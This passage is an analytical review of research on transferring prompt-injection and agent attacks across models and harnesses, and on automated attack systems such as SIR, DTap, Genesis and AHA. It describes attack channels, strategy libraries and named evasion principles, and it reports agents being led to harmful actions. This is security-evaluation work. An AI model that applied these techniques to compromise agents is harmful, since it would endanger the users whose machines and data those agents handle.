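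The five groups contain only 117 of the 8,648 successful attacks. In each of the four groups that cover the most scenarios, a single participant wrote all the attacks. These four groups therefore show what one person can do by reusing a template, but they are weaker evidence of how often different attackers arrive at the same template. Nine people wrote the attacks in the remaining group, which open with harmless text.

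### An earlier competition

Gray Swan had run a larger competition in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded over 62,000 times against 22 models. Participants could attack agents directly in conversation or through planted content, and they didn't have to hide what the agent had done.

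Zou and colleagues filtered the successful attacks with a stricter judge and tested the 4,700 they kept on 19 models. Attacks from more robust models again transferred better. Attacks that worked on one model also tended to work on others from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the results, Zou put transfer between models at 15–50%. Participants in this competition could also move between models, so the results don't show whether shared ideas inflate the rates.

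Even modest transfer rates can make a store of old attacks useful. Models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one stored attack per scenario, and most failed in nearly all scenarios with ten. Repeated attempts explain the increase, since ten independent attacks that each work 20% of the time have an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8^10). The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not in the competition, so nobody had selected the attacks for success on them.

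### Ordinary requests that lead to harm

Some failures occur without malicious text. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoElicit, a system that rewrites harmless requests until an agent that controls a computer does something unsafe. AutoElicit uses a language model to propose a plausible accident and a small change to the request that would make the accident more likely. It then runs the agent and revises the wording up to ten times, rejecting versions that are unrealistic or ask for harm outright. In one case, a user asked for a restricted account, and the agent turned on password login for the whole machine.

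Jones and colleagues tested transfer with 117 requests that people had confirmed led to harm. AutoElicit had found 50 of them on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 67 on Claude Opus 4.5. They ran each request three times on seven other agents and counted it as a success if at least one run caused harm. Overall success rates ranged from 35.0% on EvoCUA-32B to 53.8% on OpenCUA-72B. On all seven agents, requests found on Opus succeeded more often (43.3–56.7%) than those found on Haiku (20.0–50.0%).

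This result resembles the Arena's and avoids the problem of people carrying ideas between models, but "stronger" means something different here. Opus is the more capable agent, and AutoElicit didn't find it harder to break. In the main experiments, with the same rewriting model, rewritten requests led to harm in about 86% of cases on Opus and 61–73% on Haiku, although the Opus tests used a smaller sample. A stricter filter therefore doesn't obviously explain why requests from Opus transfer better.

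Another possible explanation is that the automated system carried ideas from one target to another, as a participant can. The people checking the Opus results worked on a subset that Jones and colleagues had chosen because it produced the most severe harms on Haiku. If the 67 requests came from that subset, their starting points had already worked on one agent before AutoElicit refined them on another.

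Counting a request as a success when at least one of three runs causes harm also raises the rates. A request that causes harm in 20% of independent runs would count as a success 49% of the time. The comparison covers seven new agents but doesn't include repeat runs on Haiku or Opus, so the transfer rates can't be compared with a source rate. A fresh search on OpenAI's Operator caused harm more often than replaying requests did. With up to ten rounds of rewriting, AutoElicit caused harm from 82% of starting points in one group of tasks and 68% in another, compared with 48.7% for the replayed requests. This comparison is rough because the requests and the judging differed.

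### The same attacks in different harnesses

The Arena's matrix compares models, but companies deploy models inside harnesses. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied both the model and the harness in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*. The platform has more than 50 simulated services, including copies of Gmail, PayPal and Slack. Its judges inspect the state of these services after each attack, for example whether a payment went through.

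DTap's automated attacker has a memory organised by risk category, malicious goal and threat model (what the attacker can control). The memory holds full records of successful attacks and general lessons from them, along with common reasons for failure. Given a new goal, the attacker looks up experience with similar goals and then chooses among more than 200 strategies. It follows an ε-greedy rule, trying something new with probability ε and otherwise using what has worked before. It mostly explores at first and relies more on memory later.

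When an attack fails, a second judge reads the record to find out why. The attacker can then move the planted text somewhere else if the agent never saw it, or disguise it better if the agent saw it and rejected it.

Building the benchmark took about 16,000 hours of expert work and $120,000 in model fees, so Chen and colleagues searched for attacks on only one surrogate agent, GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's agent framework, with up to ten rounds per goal. They then replayed selected successful attacks on eight other combinations of model and harness. When they gave the agents the same malicious goals without any attack, almost all refused.

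The success rate of indirect attacks ranged from 17.7% on GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw, an open-source computer-use agent, to 55.7% on Gemini 3 Pro in Google's framework. Similarity to the surrogate did not predict the results well. GPT-5.2 shared the surrogate's framework and model family, but attacks on it succeeded only 46.7% of the time.

GPT-5.2 gives the clearest view of the harness, because Chen and colleagues tested it in two:

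| Attacks on GPT-5.2 | OpenAI's framework | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect, all domains | 46.7% | 35.6% |
| Indirect, workplace tasks | 63.1% | 26.1% |
| Indirect, legal tasks | 66.2% | 65.0% |
| Indirect, medical tasks | 47.2% | 48.2% |
| Direct, all domains | 58.8% | 38.6% |

Switching the harness to OpenClaw, with the same model and attacks, cut the attack success rate by more than half on workplace tasks but made almost no difference on legal and medical ones. A tester who replayed only the workplace attacks might conclude that the switch had fixed most of the problem.

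Part of the difference may come from the channel that carries the attack. Attackers can plant instructions in ordinary content such as email, in tool descriptions, or in skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent loads for a particular job. Across agents, attacks through tools and skills worked more often than attacks through ordinary content. OpenClaw was much more resistant to attacks through tool descriptions than OpenAI's and Google's frameworks. Testers therefore need to record a stored attack's channel as well as its source model, or the next tester can't tell where it is likely to work.

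DTap's attacks all come from a single surrogate, so the results can't show whether a more robust source would have produced better ones. The surrogate is not among the eight agents in the results, so their success rates can't be compared with a rerun on the surrogate itself. The replays also don't measure how much the attacker's memory contributed, since the attacks were already complete.

### Who can check the results

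Gray Swan has published the Arena's scenarios and judges, but only 95 of its attacks, which broke Qwen3 VL and did not work on any closed-source model. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI received the full dataset.

Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, says that developers can train defences on the attacks they receive, while those withheld from them remain useful for future tests. He argues that the 95 public attacks are safe to release because they don't compromise proprietary systems. Leaving the rest unpublished is a reasonable precaution, since many of them may still work on products in use.

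Because Gray Swan has published only some of the attacks, independent researchers can't reproduce the matrix. The public attacks are also a misleading sample, because Gray Swan chose them for failing to transfer. Anyone who replays them on the closed models from the competition should expect a success rate near zero, whatever the rate for the full set. Gray Swan offers to run the full benchmark on request, so developers can test new models, but outsiders can't examine the unpublished attacks.

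Several of the organisations with access also helped with the study. CAISI contributed to the analysis methods, and Anthropic proposed the competition and commented on its design and on the paper. Gray Swan could allow more independent checking, without releasing any attack text, by publishing a table of each attack's scenario, source model, anonymous author and result on every target. Outsiders could then compare models within the same scenarios and see how much the results depend on a few participants.

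Restricted access also makes later scores harder to interpret. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5 on an indirect prompt injection benchmark. If that benchmark uses attacks from the Arena, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement comes from training on similar attacks.

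For the 2025 competition, Zou and colleagues planned to release test cases but run the benchmark as a private leaderboard, to limit misuse and to stop developers from tuning models to known attacks. Jones and colleagues could be more open because their requests look harmless. They released AutoElicit's code, all 117 requests, and 132 records of agents causing harm, so other researchers can add the missing repeat runs on Haiku and Opus.

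## Do general strategies transfer when exact attacks do not?

When Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 on Claude Opus 4.5, only 1–5% worked. New texts built on the same ideas as the failed attacks might have worked. Strategy libraries rely on this possibility, since the attacker keeps only the idea and writes a new payload for each case.

A successful new payload doesn't prove that the stored strategy helped, because a capable attacker model might have found the same attack without it. A full test would compare three attackers on the new target: one that replays old payloads, one that writes new payloads without the strategy, and one that writes new ones with it. The last two should get the same number of attempts.

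### How SIR learns principles

Xiong and colleagues designed SIR to attack agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. In each test case, a user asks the agent to set something up with the help of a forum thread, and the attacker controls one comment in the thread. The attacker tries to harm the user's machine, for example by deleting a file or stopping a service.

The researchers wrote eleven principles for SIR to start from. Seven concern what the comment conveys, such as presenting the harmful step as a prerequisite, and four concern delivery, such as matching the tone of nearby comments. The principles drew on attack families from the Arena and similar competitions, so SIR starts with some guidance from earlier attacks.

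In an inner loop, the attacker model, Grok 4.3, drafts an attack comment from the user's task and the harmful goal. It then selects principles that suit the case, typically two to four, and rewrites the draft to apply them together. In a last pass, it removes suspicious wording and takes account of any principles SIR has learned so far. The testing program then plants the comment and runs the agent.

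An outer loop turns failed runs into new principles. SIR condenses the record of each failed run to about 650 tokens, keeping the comment, the agent's stated reasoning, any error messages and the final action. An analyser, also Grok 4.3, identifies what blocked the attack, such as the agent distrusting the comment's source or recognising that a file was sensitive. It then writes a principle with a name, the diagnosis, a proposed way around the obstacle, advice on applying it, and an example. SIR discards near-duplicates and keeps the top five. Because all cases share this library and SIR updates it immediately, a failure on one case can shape the first attempt on the next.

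The judge is a program that inspects the machine's state after the run. It counts an attack as successful only if the agent achieved the attacker's goal and also completed the user's task. Requiring both made a small difference. On Claude Opus 4.6, the agent achieved the attacker's goal in 30 of 50 cases and also completed the user's task in 27 of them. The corresponding figures were 16 and 14 on Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 12 and 12 on Claude Opus 4.8.

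The requirement also affects what SIR learns. If the agent deletes the file but fails to complete the user's task, SIR treats the run as a failure and looks for the defence that stopped the attack, although no defence did.

### What the learned principles add

Xiong and colleagues ran SIR with and without the outer loop to measure how much learning from failures helps, allowing both versions up to ten attempts per case. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals for each success rate.

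| Target | Original principles only | With learned principles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17 of 50 (22–48%) | 27 of 50 (40–67%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 50 (4–21%) | 12 of 50 (14–37%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4 of 50 (3–19%) | 14 of 50 (17–42%) |

When SIR retries a case, it can use lessons from its last failure on that case as well as lessons from other cases. Either or both could have produced the gains of 7 to 10 cases, but only lessons from other cases count as reuse.

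Lessons from other cases probably explain much of SIR's gain on Opus 4.6. The cases SIR broke there took an average of 1.2 attempts, so at least 21 of the 27 successes came on the first attempt, before SIR had any failure on that case to learn from. Without learned principles, SIR broke only 17 cases in up to ten attempts each. On Opus 4.8 and Gemini, successes took 3.2 and 2.7 attempts on average, so retries may have mattered more.

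### Principles on new models

Xiong and colleagues then took two principles that SIR had learned on Opus 4.6 and gave them, one at a time, to an attacker facing each of the other two agents. "Error corroboration" links the harmful step to an error the agent will run into anyway. "Conditional deferred execution" words the step as advice for later instead of a command. The attacker again had up to ten attempts per case, but SIR learned nothing new during the test.

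| Target | Original principles only | With error corroboration | With conditional deferred execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 50, or 10% (4–21%) | 8 of 50, or 16% (8–29%) | 7 of 50, or 14% (7–26%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4 of 50, or 8% (3–19%) | 9 of 50, or 18% (10–31%) | 6 of 50, or 12% (6–24%) |

All four results are better than the baseline, but only by two to five cases out of 50. The intervals overlap heavily, but this doesn't rule out a real difference because the attackers faced the same cases. Xiong and colleagues use an exact McNemar test, which accounts for that pairing, to compare SIR with other attack methods, but they don't apply it to the transfer results.

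The test ignores cases on which both attackers succeed or both fail. Let b be the number of cases that only the attacker with the extra principle breaks, and c the number that only the attacker without it breaks. If the principle makes no difference, each of these b + c cases is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least this uneven is:

p = 2 × [C(b + c, 0) + C(b + c, 1) + … + C(b + c, m)] ÷ 2^(b + c)

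Here m is the smaller of b and c, C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n, and any result above 1 counts as 1.

The published totals give only b − c, the net gain. The result most favourable to the principle is c = 0, where it loses no cases, and the formula reduces to 2 ÷ 2^b. A net gain of two cases then gives p = 0.5, three gives 0.25 and five gives 0.06. Even on this assumption, none of the four results reaches the usual threshold of 0.05, which requires a net gain of at least six. Error corroboration had a net gain of eight cases over the two targets combined, which would meet the threshold if it lost no more than two. However, combining the targets counts the same 50 cases twice, so this is suggestive at best.

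By the same calculation, the evidence that learned principles helped in the ablation is stronger. On Gemini, the attacker without them broke only four cases. Even if the attacker with them had failed on all four and broken 14 others, p would be 0.03. The gain on Opus 4.6 is statistically significant if the attacker with the principles failed on no more than five of the cases that the attacker without them broke. For Opus 4.8, the limit is one case.

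Borrowed principles also helped less than learning on the target. On Opus 4.8, SIR broke 12 cases with principles it learned on that model and 8 with the better of the two borrowed principles. On Gemini, the figures were 14 and 9. The comparison gives learning on the target an advantage, because each borrowed principle was used alone while SIR's own library could hold five.

This experiment did not replay the comments that succeeded against Opus 4.6 on the other agents, so we don't know whether they would have worked unchanged. The closest evidence comes from the benchmark's standard attack, a fixed template with the harmful goal filled in. It succeeded in eight cases on Opus 4.6, two on Opus 4.8 and none on Gemini. This shows that a fixed text can lose its effect on other models, but nobody had developed the template against Opus 4.6.

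### Principles on new tasks

In the held-out test, the attacker had one attempt at each of 50 new cases, using either the original principles alone or those principles plus SIR's learned library. The library was frozen, and the analyser was switched off. Xiong and colleagues report no intervals for this test, so the ranges below come from applying their formula to the counts.

| Target | Original principles only | With the learned library |
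|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 of 50, or 28% (17–42%) | 24 of 50, or 48% (35–61%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 of 50, or 12% (6–24%) | 10 of 50, or 20% (11–33%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3 of 50, or 6% (2–16%) | 13 of 50, or 26% (16–40%) |

The gain on Gemini is too large to attribute to chance, since p is at most 0.02 however the cases overlap. The gain on Opus 4.6 is statistically significant if the library lost no more than five cases that the original principles won. The gain of four cases on Opus 4.8 could be due to chance, since p is at least 0.13.

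However, the new cases are a lot like the old ones. The user wanted to install a browser extension or set up a terminal shortcut in the original cases, and wants to install a Python package in all 50 held-out cases. In both sets, the agent looks for instructions on the same forum, and the attacker controls one comment. Each held-out case pairs the new task with a harmful goal that may have appeared before. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't show transfer to other applications or other ways of planting an attack. They say only that the library was discovered on the original tasks, so it's unclear whether each agent faced principles learned from its own failures or from another agent's.

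With the library, one attempt per held-out case did almost as well as SIR's full ten attempts on the original cases (24, 10 and 13 successes, compared with 27, 12 and 14). The original principles alone also did about as well with one attempt on the held-out cases as with ten on the original ones, so the held-out cases were probably easier, and the comparison doesn't show that the library saved nine attempts.

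The library also stores an example with each principle. Xiong and colleagues publish one sample attack for each agent, and all of them predict the same installation error as the example stored under error corroboration, so the attacker may be copying part of an old payload. Copying is less likely to explain the held-out results, because that error comes from installing the browser extension and wouldn't fit a Python package.

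All of these results depend on principles from a single run of the learning process. SIR updates its library after every failure, so a different order of cases could have produced different principles. Xiong and colleagues didn't repeat the process to check, citing the cost of $150 to $250 per round of feedback on the Claude models. Nearly all of that goes on running the agents, since the analyser accounts for at most $10 a round.

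### Successes, failures or both?

SIR learns only from failures, whereas AutoDAN-Turbo learns from changes that raised an attack's score. A failed run often includes the agent's stated reason for refusing, from which the attacker can learn what to avoid. But the failure doesn't show that the analyser's proposed fix works, so SIR has to test each new principle in later attacks.

*Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (Hou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SAVOR, a system that tests which past attacks are best to learn from. SAVOR groups the attacks by the agent's role and the topic of the attack goal. For each group, it writes one set of strategies from the successes, one from the failures and one from both. It tries all three sets on validation cases and uses the best one to update its memory. An update can add a strategy, remove a redundant one or state when a strategy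 applies.

After training, SAVOR freezes the memory and writes one payload for each test case, with no feedback from the target. Hou and colleagues tested it on two benchmarks with three target models. On Agent Security Bench, where the attacks tried to make agents use tools that had not appeared in training, strategy learning raised the average success rate by 23.1 percentage points over the same injection method without it. On OpenClaw-IPI, where the attack goals were new, the gain was 28.6 points.

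These gains are less likely to be due to chance than most of SIR's, since they come from 200 test cases per model on the first benchmark and 60 on the second. Success rates on Agent Security Bench may be inflated because it makes the attacker's tool available at every stage of the task. OpenClaw-IPI avoids this by letting the agent choose its own tools and checking what it actually did, but two of the three tools in its test cases also appeared in training.

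*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes PIMiner, which uses failures to limit where it applies a strategy. It keeps a file for each strategy with the target models and tasks the strategy suits, a template, examples and the conditions under which it fails. If an attack works somewhere new, PIMiner widens the recorded scope. If a strategy keeps failing, PIMiner narrows the scope and notes the reason, so even a campaign with no successes improves the strategy library. A separate model reads the scopes and examples and chooses a few strategies for each new case. If none fits, the attacker starts from scratch.

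Wang and colleagues trained PIMiner on eight pairs of benchmark and target model, one after another. With up to ten attempts per test case, it succeeded on 16 of 21 cases from the IPIArena benchmark against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 13 against GPT-5.1 and 9 against Claude Sonnet 4.5. These totals don't show how much the library contributed, because PIMiner also learns from its earlier attempts on the test cases.

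### Genesis: a library for web agents

*Genesis* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested libraries on a much larger set of tasks. Its attacker hides text in a web page's code, where a person viewing the page wouldn't see it. The hidden text is meant to change one detail of the agent's action, such as making it buy a different stock from the one the user asked for.

Genesis has an attacker, a scorer and a strategist. The attacker retrieves the ten strategies from the most similar past tasks. It prompts a language model to modify those that scored below 5 out of 10 and to combine the strengths of those that scored above 5. It then writes a payload using the old and new strategies. The scorer gives 10 if the agent takes exactly the intended action, and otherwise a language model assigns 1 to 9 for partial progress. Finally, the strategist summarises the lessons from the attempt and stores them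 as either a written description or code.

Zhang and colleagues built libraries on 240 training tasks and tested them on 600 others, counting a success if any of ten attempts worked. The tasks covered finance, medicine, housing and cooking. In the transfer test, they built the library with one language model and used it with another, and compared the results with a version of Genesis that started with an empty library. These are the average success rates against SeeAct, one of their two web agents:

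| Model used in testing | Empty library at the start | Library built with the same model | Library built with another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 53.0% | 54.7% (Gemini 2.5 Flash), 55.3% (GPT-5) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.1% | 44.9% | 41.7% (GPT-4o), 38.2% (GPT-5) |
| GPT-5 | 19.3% | 24.0% | 21.5% (GPT-4o), 20.8% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

Zhang and colleagues describe the strategies as highly transferable, which fits the results on GPT-4o but is too strong for GPT-5. On GPT-4o, borrowed libraries added more than 10 points and did slightly better than the model's own. On GPT-5, they added only 1.5 and 2.2 points. With 600 tasks, chance could produce a difference of about 4 or 5 points if the two sets of results were independent. The comparison is paired, so the margin of error may be smaller, but gains this small are still weak evidence.

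The baseline is demanding because Genesis starts with an empty library but adds strategies as it works through the test tasks, so the comparison measures the benefit of starting with strategies from training. With no library, the success rate on GPT-4o was 29.9%. Learning during the test therefore accounts for more of Genesis's success than the strategies from training, though removing the library also disables the steps that modify and combine strategies.

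Another problem is that the same language model ran both the web agent and the attacker, so replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 changed both the target and the model that interpreted the stored strategies. GPT-5 may have been harder to attack, or it may have used GPT-4o's strategies less effectively. Xiong and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by testing every target with the same attacker.

Genesis offers some support for storing strategies in plain language. When Zhang and colleagues limited the strategy library to verbal descriptions, the success rate on GPT-4o was 48.8%, compared with 32.4% for a library of only code. A library containing both did best, at 53.0%.

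An attacker can also reuse a policy for choosing what to combine, without any new strategies. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) trained such policies by trial and error on one model and used them on another without retraining. In one test, a policy trained on Llama 3 succeeded 31.2% of the time on Mistral, compared with 36.3% when the model stayed the same. A policy that explored less succeeded 55.5% of the time on the new model, compared with 56.7% when the model stayed the same. The transferred policies did better on the new model than choosing at random.

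### Strategies against replay

Li, Li and Shao (2026), in *TreeTeaming*, compared strategies with exact attacks directly. They tested chat models that accept images, not agents. Their system arranges strategies in a tree, with broad ideas branching into specific ones, and turns each specific strategy into combinations of text and images. When moving to a new model, they either replayed the finished attacks or kept the tree and generated new attacks from it. These are the success rates on 500 harmful requests:

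| Source and new target | Replayed attacks | New attacks from stored strategies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL to GPT-4o | 18.8% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL to GPT-4o | 29.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4o to DeepSeek-VL | 98.8% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4o to Qwen2.5-VL | 97.8% | 96.2% |

Strategies made no difference when transferred to a weaker model, where almost everything worked anyway. On GPT-4o, they did far better than replay and came close to the 87.6% that the system achieved by building a new tree on that model.

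However, the comparison favored the new attacks, because the system could revise each one up to five times after seeing how GPT-4o responded, while the replayed attacks stayed fixed. The replayed attacks worked about 30% of the time. Five independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once 83% of the time, which is about the success rate for strategies from Qwen2.5-VL. The new attacks' actual success rate on the first attempt could be higher than 30%, because some requests are easier than others, or lower, because feedback improves later attempts. Li and colleagues don't report it, so the extra attempts could explain much of the gap.

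The model that writes the attacks matters too. On the largest Qwen3-VL model, Li and colleagues gained 13.4 points by upgrading the model that turns strategies into attacks, but only 4.2 by upgrading the one that devises the strategies. With five attempts per request, a strong attack-writing model might succeed on many requests without a stored strategy, but the transfer experiment didn't include such an attacker.

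General strategies probably do transfer in some cases where exact attacks fail, but no experiment here shows how much of the success comes from the strategy. Li and colleagues replayed attacks but did not test an attacker without strategies, while Xiong and colleagues tested an attacker without the learned principles but did not replay attacks. The gap could be filled with fairly little work by replaying SIR's 27 successful comments from Opus 4.6 on the other two agents, ten times each, and comparing the results with those of the attackers that wrote new comments for the same cases.

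## Does recording why an attack worked make it easier to reuse?

A stored strategy gives the attacker something to try, but it doesn't help the tester interpret a failure. When an old attack fails, as the invitation did on assistant B, the new target may lack the weakness, or it may have the weakness but require a different attack.

*Agent Hacks Agent* (Mao, Zheng and Wang, 2026) proposed a way to tell these cases apart. Its system, Agent Hacks Agents (AHA), records why an attack worked and what a tester would observe if that explanation were wrong. An expanded version of the paper added more baselines, a test of transfer between harnesses and a test of repairs.

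Explanations of why an attack worked are worth keeping only if the same weaknesses recur. *Lessons from penetration tests on large scale agent systems* gives some reason to expect that they will, arguing that many vulnerabilities in AI agents belong to classes long known from earlier computing systems.

### Failures that reveal little

AHA's experiments show how easily a tester can misread a failed attack. Mao and colleagues ran models from several developers inside two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They report that on tasks from the DTap platform, Codex rejected some tool calls because the models reproduced the tools' names inconsistently, and the attacks failed with an "unsupported tool" error. A tester who looked only at the success rate would count these failures as evidence of safety.

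DTap's results were falsely reassuring in another way when agents could use their built-in tools. The agents tended to work through the command line or ask the user a question, and never touched the simulated services that the judge inspects. The attack therefore scored zero, as if the agents had refused. The researchers removed the built-in tools so that the agents had to use the services.

In a third case, AHA planted text in two places. The first copy never reached the agent because an identifier didn't match, but the second did, and the attack succeeded. With only the first copy, AHA would have recorded a failure without having tested the idea.

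### What a vulnerability concept contains

AHA stores its findings as vulnerability concepts. One of them comes from AgentHazard, a benchmark of direct attacks on agents that operate a computer:

- Mechanism: the agent accepts a claim of ownership in place of evidence about where a credential came from.
- Enabling condition: a privileged action doesn't require independent authorisation.
- Falsifier: the agent verifies ownership.
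- Evidence: eight confirmations and no falsifications.

With the falsifier, the tester knows what to look for when an attack based on this concept fails. If the agent checked who owned the credential, the failure is evidence against the concept on that target. If the agent never received the message, the failure is not evidence either way. If the agent received the message but refused for an unrelated reason, the weakness may still exist, and a different attack might exploit it.

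Each concept also has a general attack template and a prediction about where else it should work. AHA links related concepts in a graph, for example when one extends another or gets past a defence that stops the other.

### How the loop tests explanations

AHA builds a separate graph for each combination of benchmark, model and harness. Each campaign starts with an empty graph and can run up to 100 attacks. A research model, Claude Opus 4.8 for Claude Code and GPT-5.5 for Codex, plays several roles in turn:

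1. The researcher picks a test case and decides whether to look for a new mechanism, explore one that has already worked, try a promoted concept on a different category of task, or retest a doubtful one.
2. The hypothesiser writes down the mechanism, the failure it predicts and the falsifier.
3. The attack designer writes an attack to test that hypothesis, which it isn't allowed to change.
4. The testing program runs the attack in a fresh container, and the judge scores the result.
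5. The reflector compares the record with the prediction and marks the hypothesis as confirmed, falsified or inconclusive.

A critic reviews the campaign every ten attacks, without seeing the other roles' working context. It looks for repeated templates, neglected categories, vague hypotheses and attacks that only fool the judge.

Writing the hypothesis first stops the research model from inventing a reason for whatever happened. Suppose AHA predicts that the calendar assistant will leak appointments because it trusts notices from the IT department. If the record shows the assistant emailing its calendar before opening the notice, the attack succeeded, but AHA doesn't count it as confirming the hypothesis.

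The 18 campaigns used 1,228 attacks. About 38% searched for new mechanisms, 29% explored ones that had worked, and 31% tried promoted concepts in other categories. Only 18 attacks retested doubtful concepts, so concepts that did poorly at first were rarely tried again. The campaigns produced 117 promoted concepts and 269 rejected explanations. In the rejected cases, the attack text typically just asserted something, such as the sender's authority. Attacks did better when the harmful action looked like a step the agent had to complete.

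### When does AHA trust a concept?

AHA promotes a concept after at least three confirmations, provided that at least one attack actually caused harm and the concept's confidence is at least 0.6:

confidence = (confirmations + 1) ÷ (observations + 2)

The number of observations is the number of confirmations plus falsifications, so inconclusive runs don't count. The formula treats every concept as if it began with one confirmation and one falsification, which keeps a few confirmations in a row from producing a confidence near 1.

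| Confirmations | Confidence | Promoted? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80 | Yes |
| 3 of 4 | 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67 | Yes |
| 3 of 5 | 4 ÷ 7 = 0.57 | No |
| 3 of 6 | 4 ÷ 8 = 0.50 | No |

A concept with three confirmations in six observations needs two more confirmations in a row to reach 0.6. In their July paper, Mao and colleagues give a slightly looser rule, a plain confirmation rate of 60%, which 3 of 5 would meet.

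Either rule is fairly easy to satisfy. A wrong explanation that happened to fit the record half the time would have a one-in-eight chance of being confirmed three times in a row, and AHA tests many explanations. The same model writes the explanations and judges whether the record supports them, so it may repeat its own mistakes.

The confidence score also does not predict how often attacks will work. One DTap concept, confirmed in three of four observations, succeeded in 17 of the 50 new cases for which AHA chose it. An AgentHazard concept, confirmed in all 13 observations, succeeded in all 24 of its new cases.

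### One attack on each new case

For the held-out test, the researchers froze each graph. For each new task, a model read the task and the promoted concepts, chose one concept and wrote a single attack from it. The held-out set had 90 cases from AgentHazard, 56 from AgentDyn (a benchmark of indirect prompt injections) and 98 from DTap. The targets were MiniMax M2.7, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each in both harnesses.

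The baselines also searched first, then froze what they had learned and made one attack per case. They included AutoDAN-Turbo with its strategy library. AHA's attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best baseline, AutoRISE, which evolves a program that writes attacks.

The July results from Mao and colleagues also cover each benchmark's own attacks, replayed unchanged. The table shows success rates averaged over the three models. The search methods are AutoRISE; T-MAP, which keeps a varied archive of attacks; and IterInject, which refines planted text.

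| Benchmark and harness | AHA | Best of the three search methods | Benchmark's own attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard, Claude Code | 77.4% | 58.5% | 65.2% |
| AgentHazard, Codex | 74.8% | 64.5% | 54.8% |
| AgentDyn, Claude Code | 25.0% | 11.3% | 10.7% |
| AgentDyn, Codex | 20.2% | 6.6% | 5.4% |
| DTap, Claude Code | 47.6% | 41.5% | 48.6% |
| DTap, Codex | 36.7% | 34.7% | 37.1% |

AHA beat the search methods in every setting, but replaying the benchmarks' own attacks was a stronger baseline than any of them. Replay averaged a 37.0% success rate, which AHA beat by 10 points, compared with 14 points over the best search method. On DTap, replay did slightly better than AHA, with 143 successes to 140 under Claude Code and 109 to 108 under Codex, out of 294 in each case.

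Replay had an advantage because each published attack was written for the case it was tested on, while AHA had never seen that case. A tester who already had an attack for every task would have gained nothing from AHA on DTap, but replay can't be used on a new task that has no published attack.

AHA also attacked the targets less often during discovery. It used 594 attacks in the Claude Code campaigns, where every baseline used at least 826, and 634 in the Codex campaigns, where every baseline used at least 917. These counts leave out the work of the research model, which AHA calls several times for each attack, so they don't show that AHA used less compute overall.

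### Concepts on other models and harnesses

The researchers next tried concepts on targets other than the ones that had produced them. On AgentHazard under Claude Code, concepts from one model achieved an average of 88% of the success rate of the new target's own concepts. The range was wide:

| Source of the concepts | On MiniMax | On Kimi | On DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 75.6% (own) | 43.3% | 62.2% |
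| Kimi | 73.3% | 71.1% (own) | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek | 86.7% | 71.1% | 85.6% (own) |

Concepts discovered on DeepSeek worked at least as well on the other two models as concepts discovered on those models themselves. Mao and colleagues infer that the failures come from the way agents carry out tasks, and that a particular model "only hosts" them. This inference goes too far, since the models may share weaknesses because their developers trained them in similar ways, or the attack-writing model may be good enough to succeed with any reasonable concept. The models also fail fairly easily on AgentHazard, where borrowed concepts succeeded 67.8% of the time, only slightly more often than the benchmark's own attacks (65.2%).

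Concepts kept most of their benefit when moved to a different harness, though their success rates fell. Concepts from Claude Code succeeded in 37.7% of cases on Codex, 6.21 points below Codex's own concepts. Concepts from Codex succeeded in 40.8% of cases on Claude Code, 9.17 points below Claude Code's own. These losses may not all come from the harness, because Opus 4.8 discovered the Claude Code concepts and GPT-5.5 discovered the Codex ones.

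### Concepts on other benchmarks

Moving to another benchmark changes the tasks and often the way the attack reaches the agent. These are the average success rates under Claude Code:

| Concepts from | Tested on | Borrowed concepts | Target benchmark's own concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | AgentHazard | 53.7% | 77.4% |
| DTap | AgentDyn | 7.7% | 25.0% |
| AgentHazard | DTap, direct attacks | 49.6% | 53.9% |
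| AgentHazard | DTap, indirect attacks | 28.1% | 41.8% |
| AgentDyn | DTap, direct attacks | 42.6% | 53.9% |
| AgentDyn | DTap, indirect attacks | 41.8% | 41.8% |

The most impressive results come from AgentDyn, where AHA promoted only 15 concepts, all from indirect attacks. These concepts worked as well on DTap's indirect cases as the concepts found on DTap itself. They also worked on direct attacks, where copying an old injection would make little sense.

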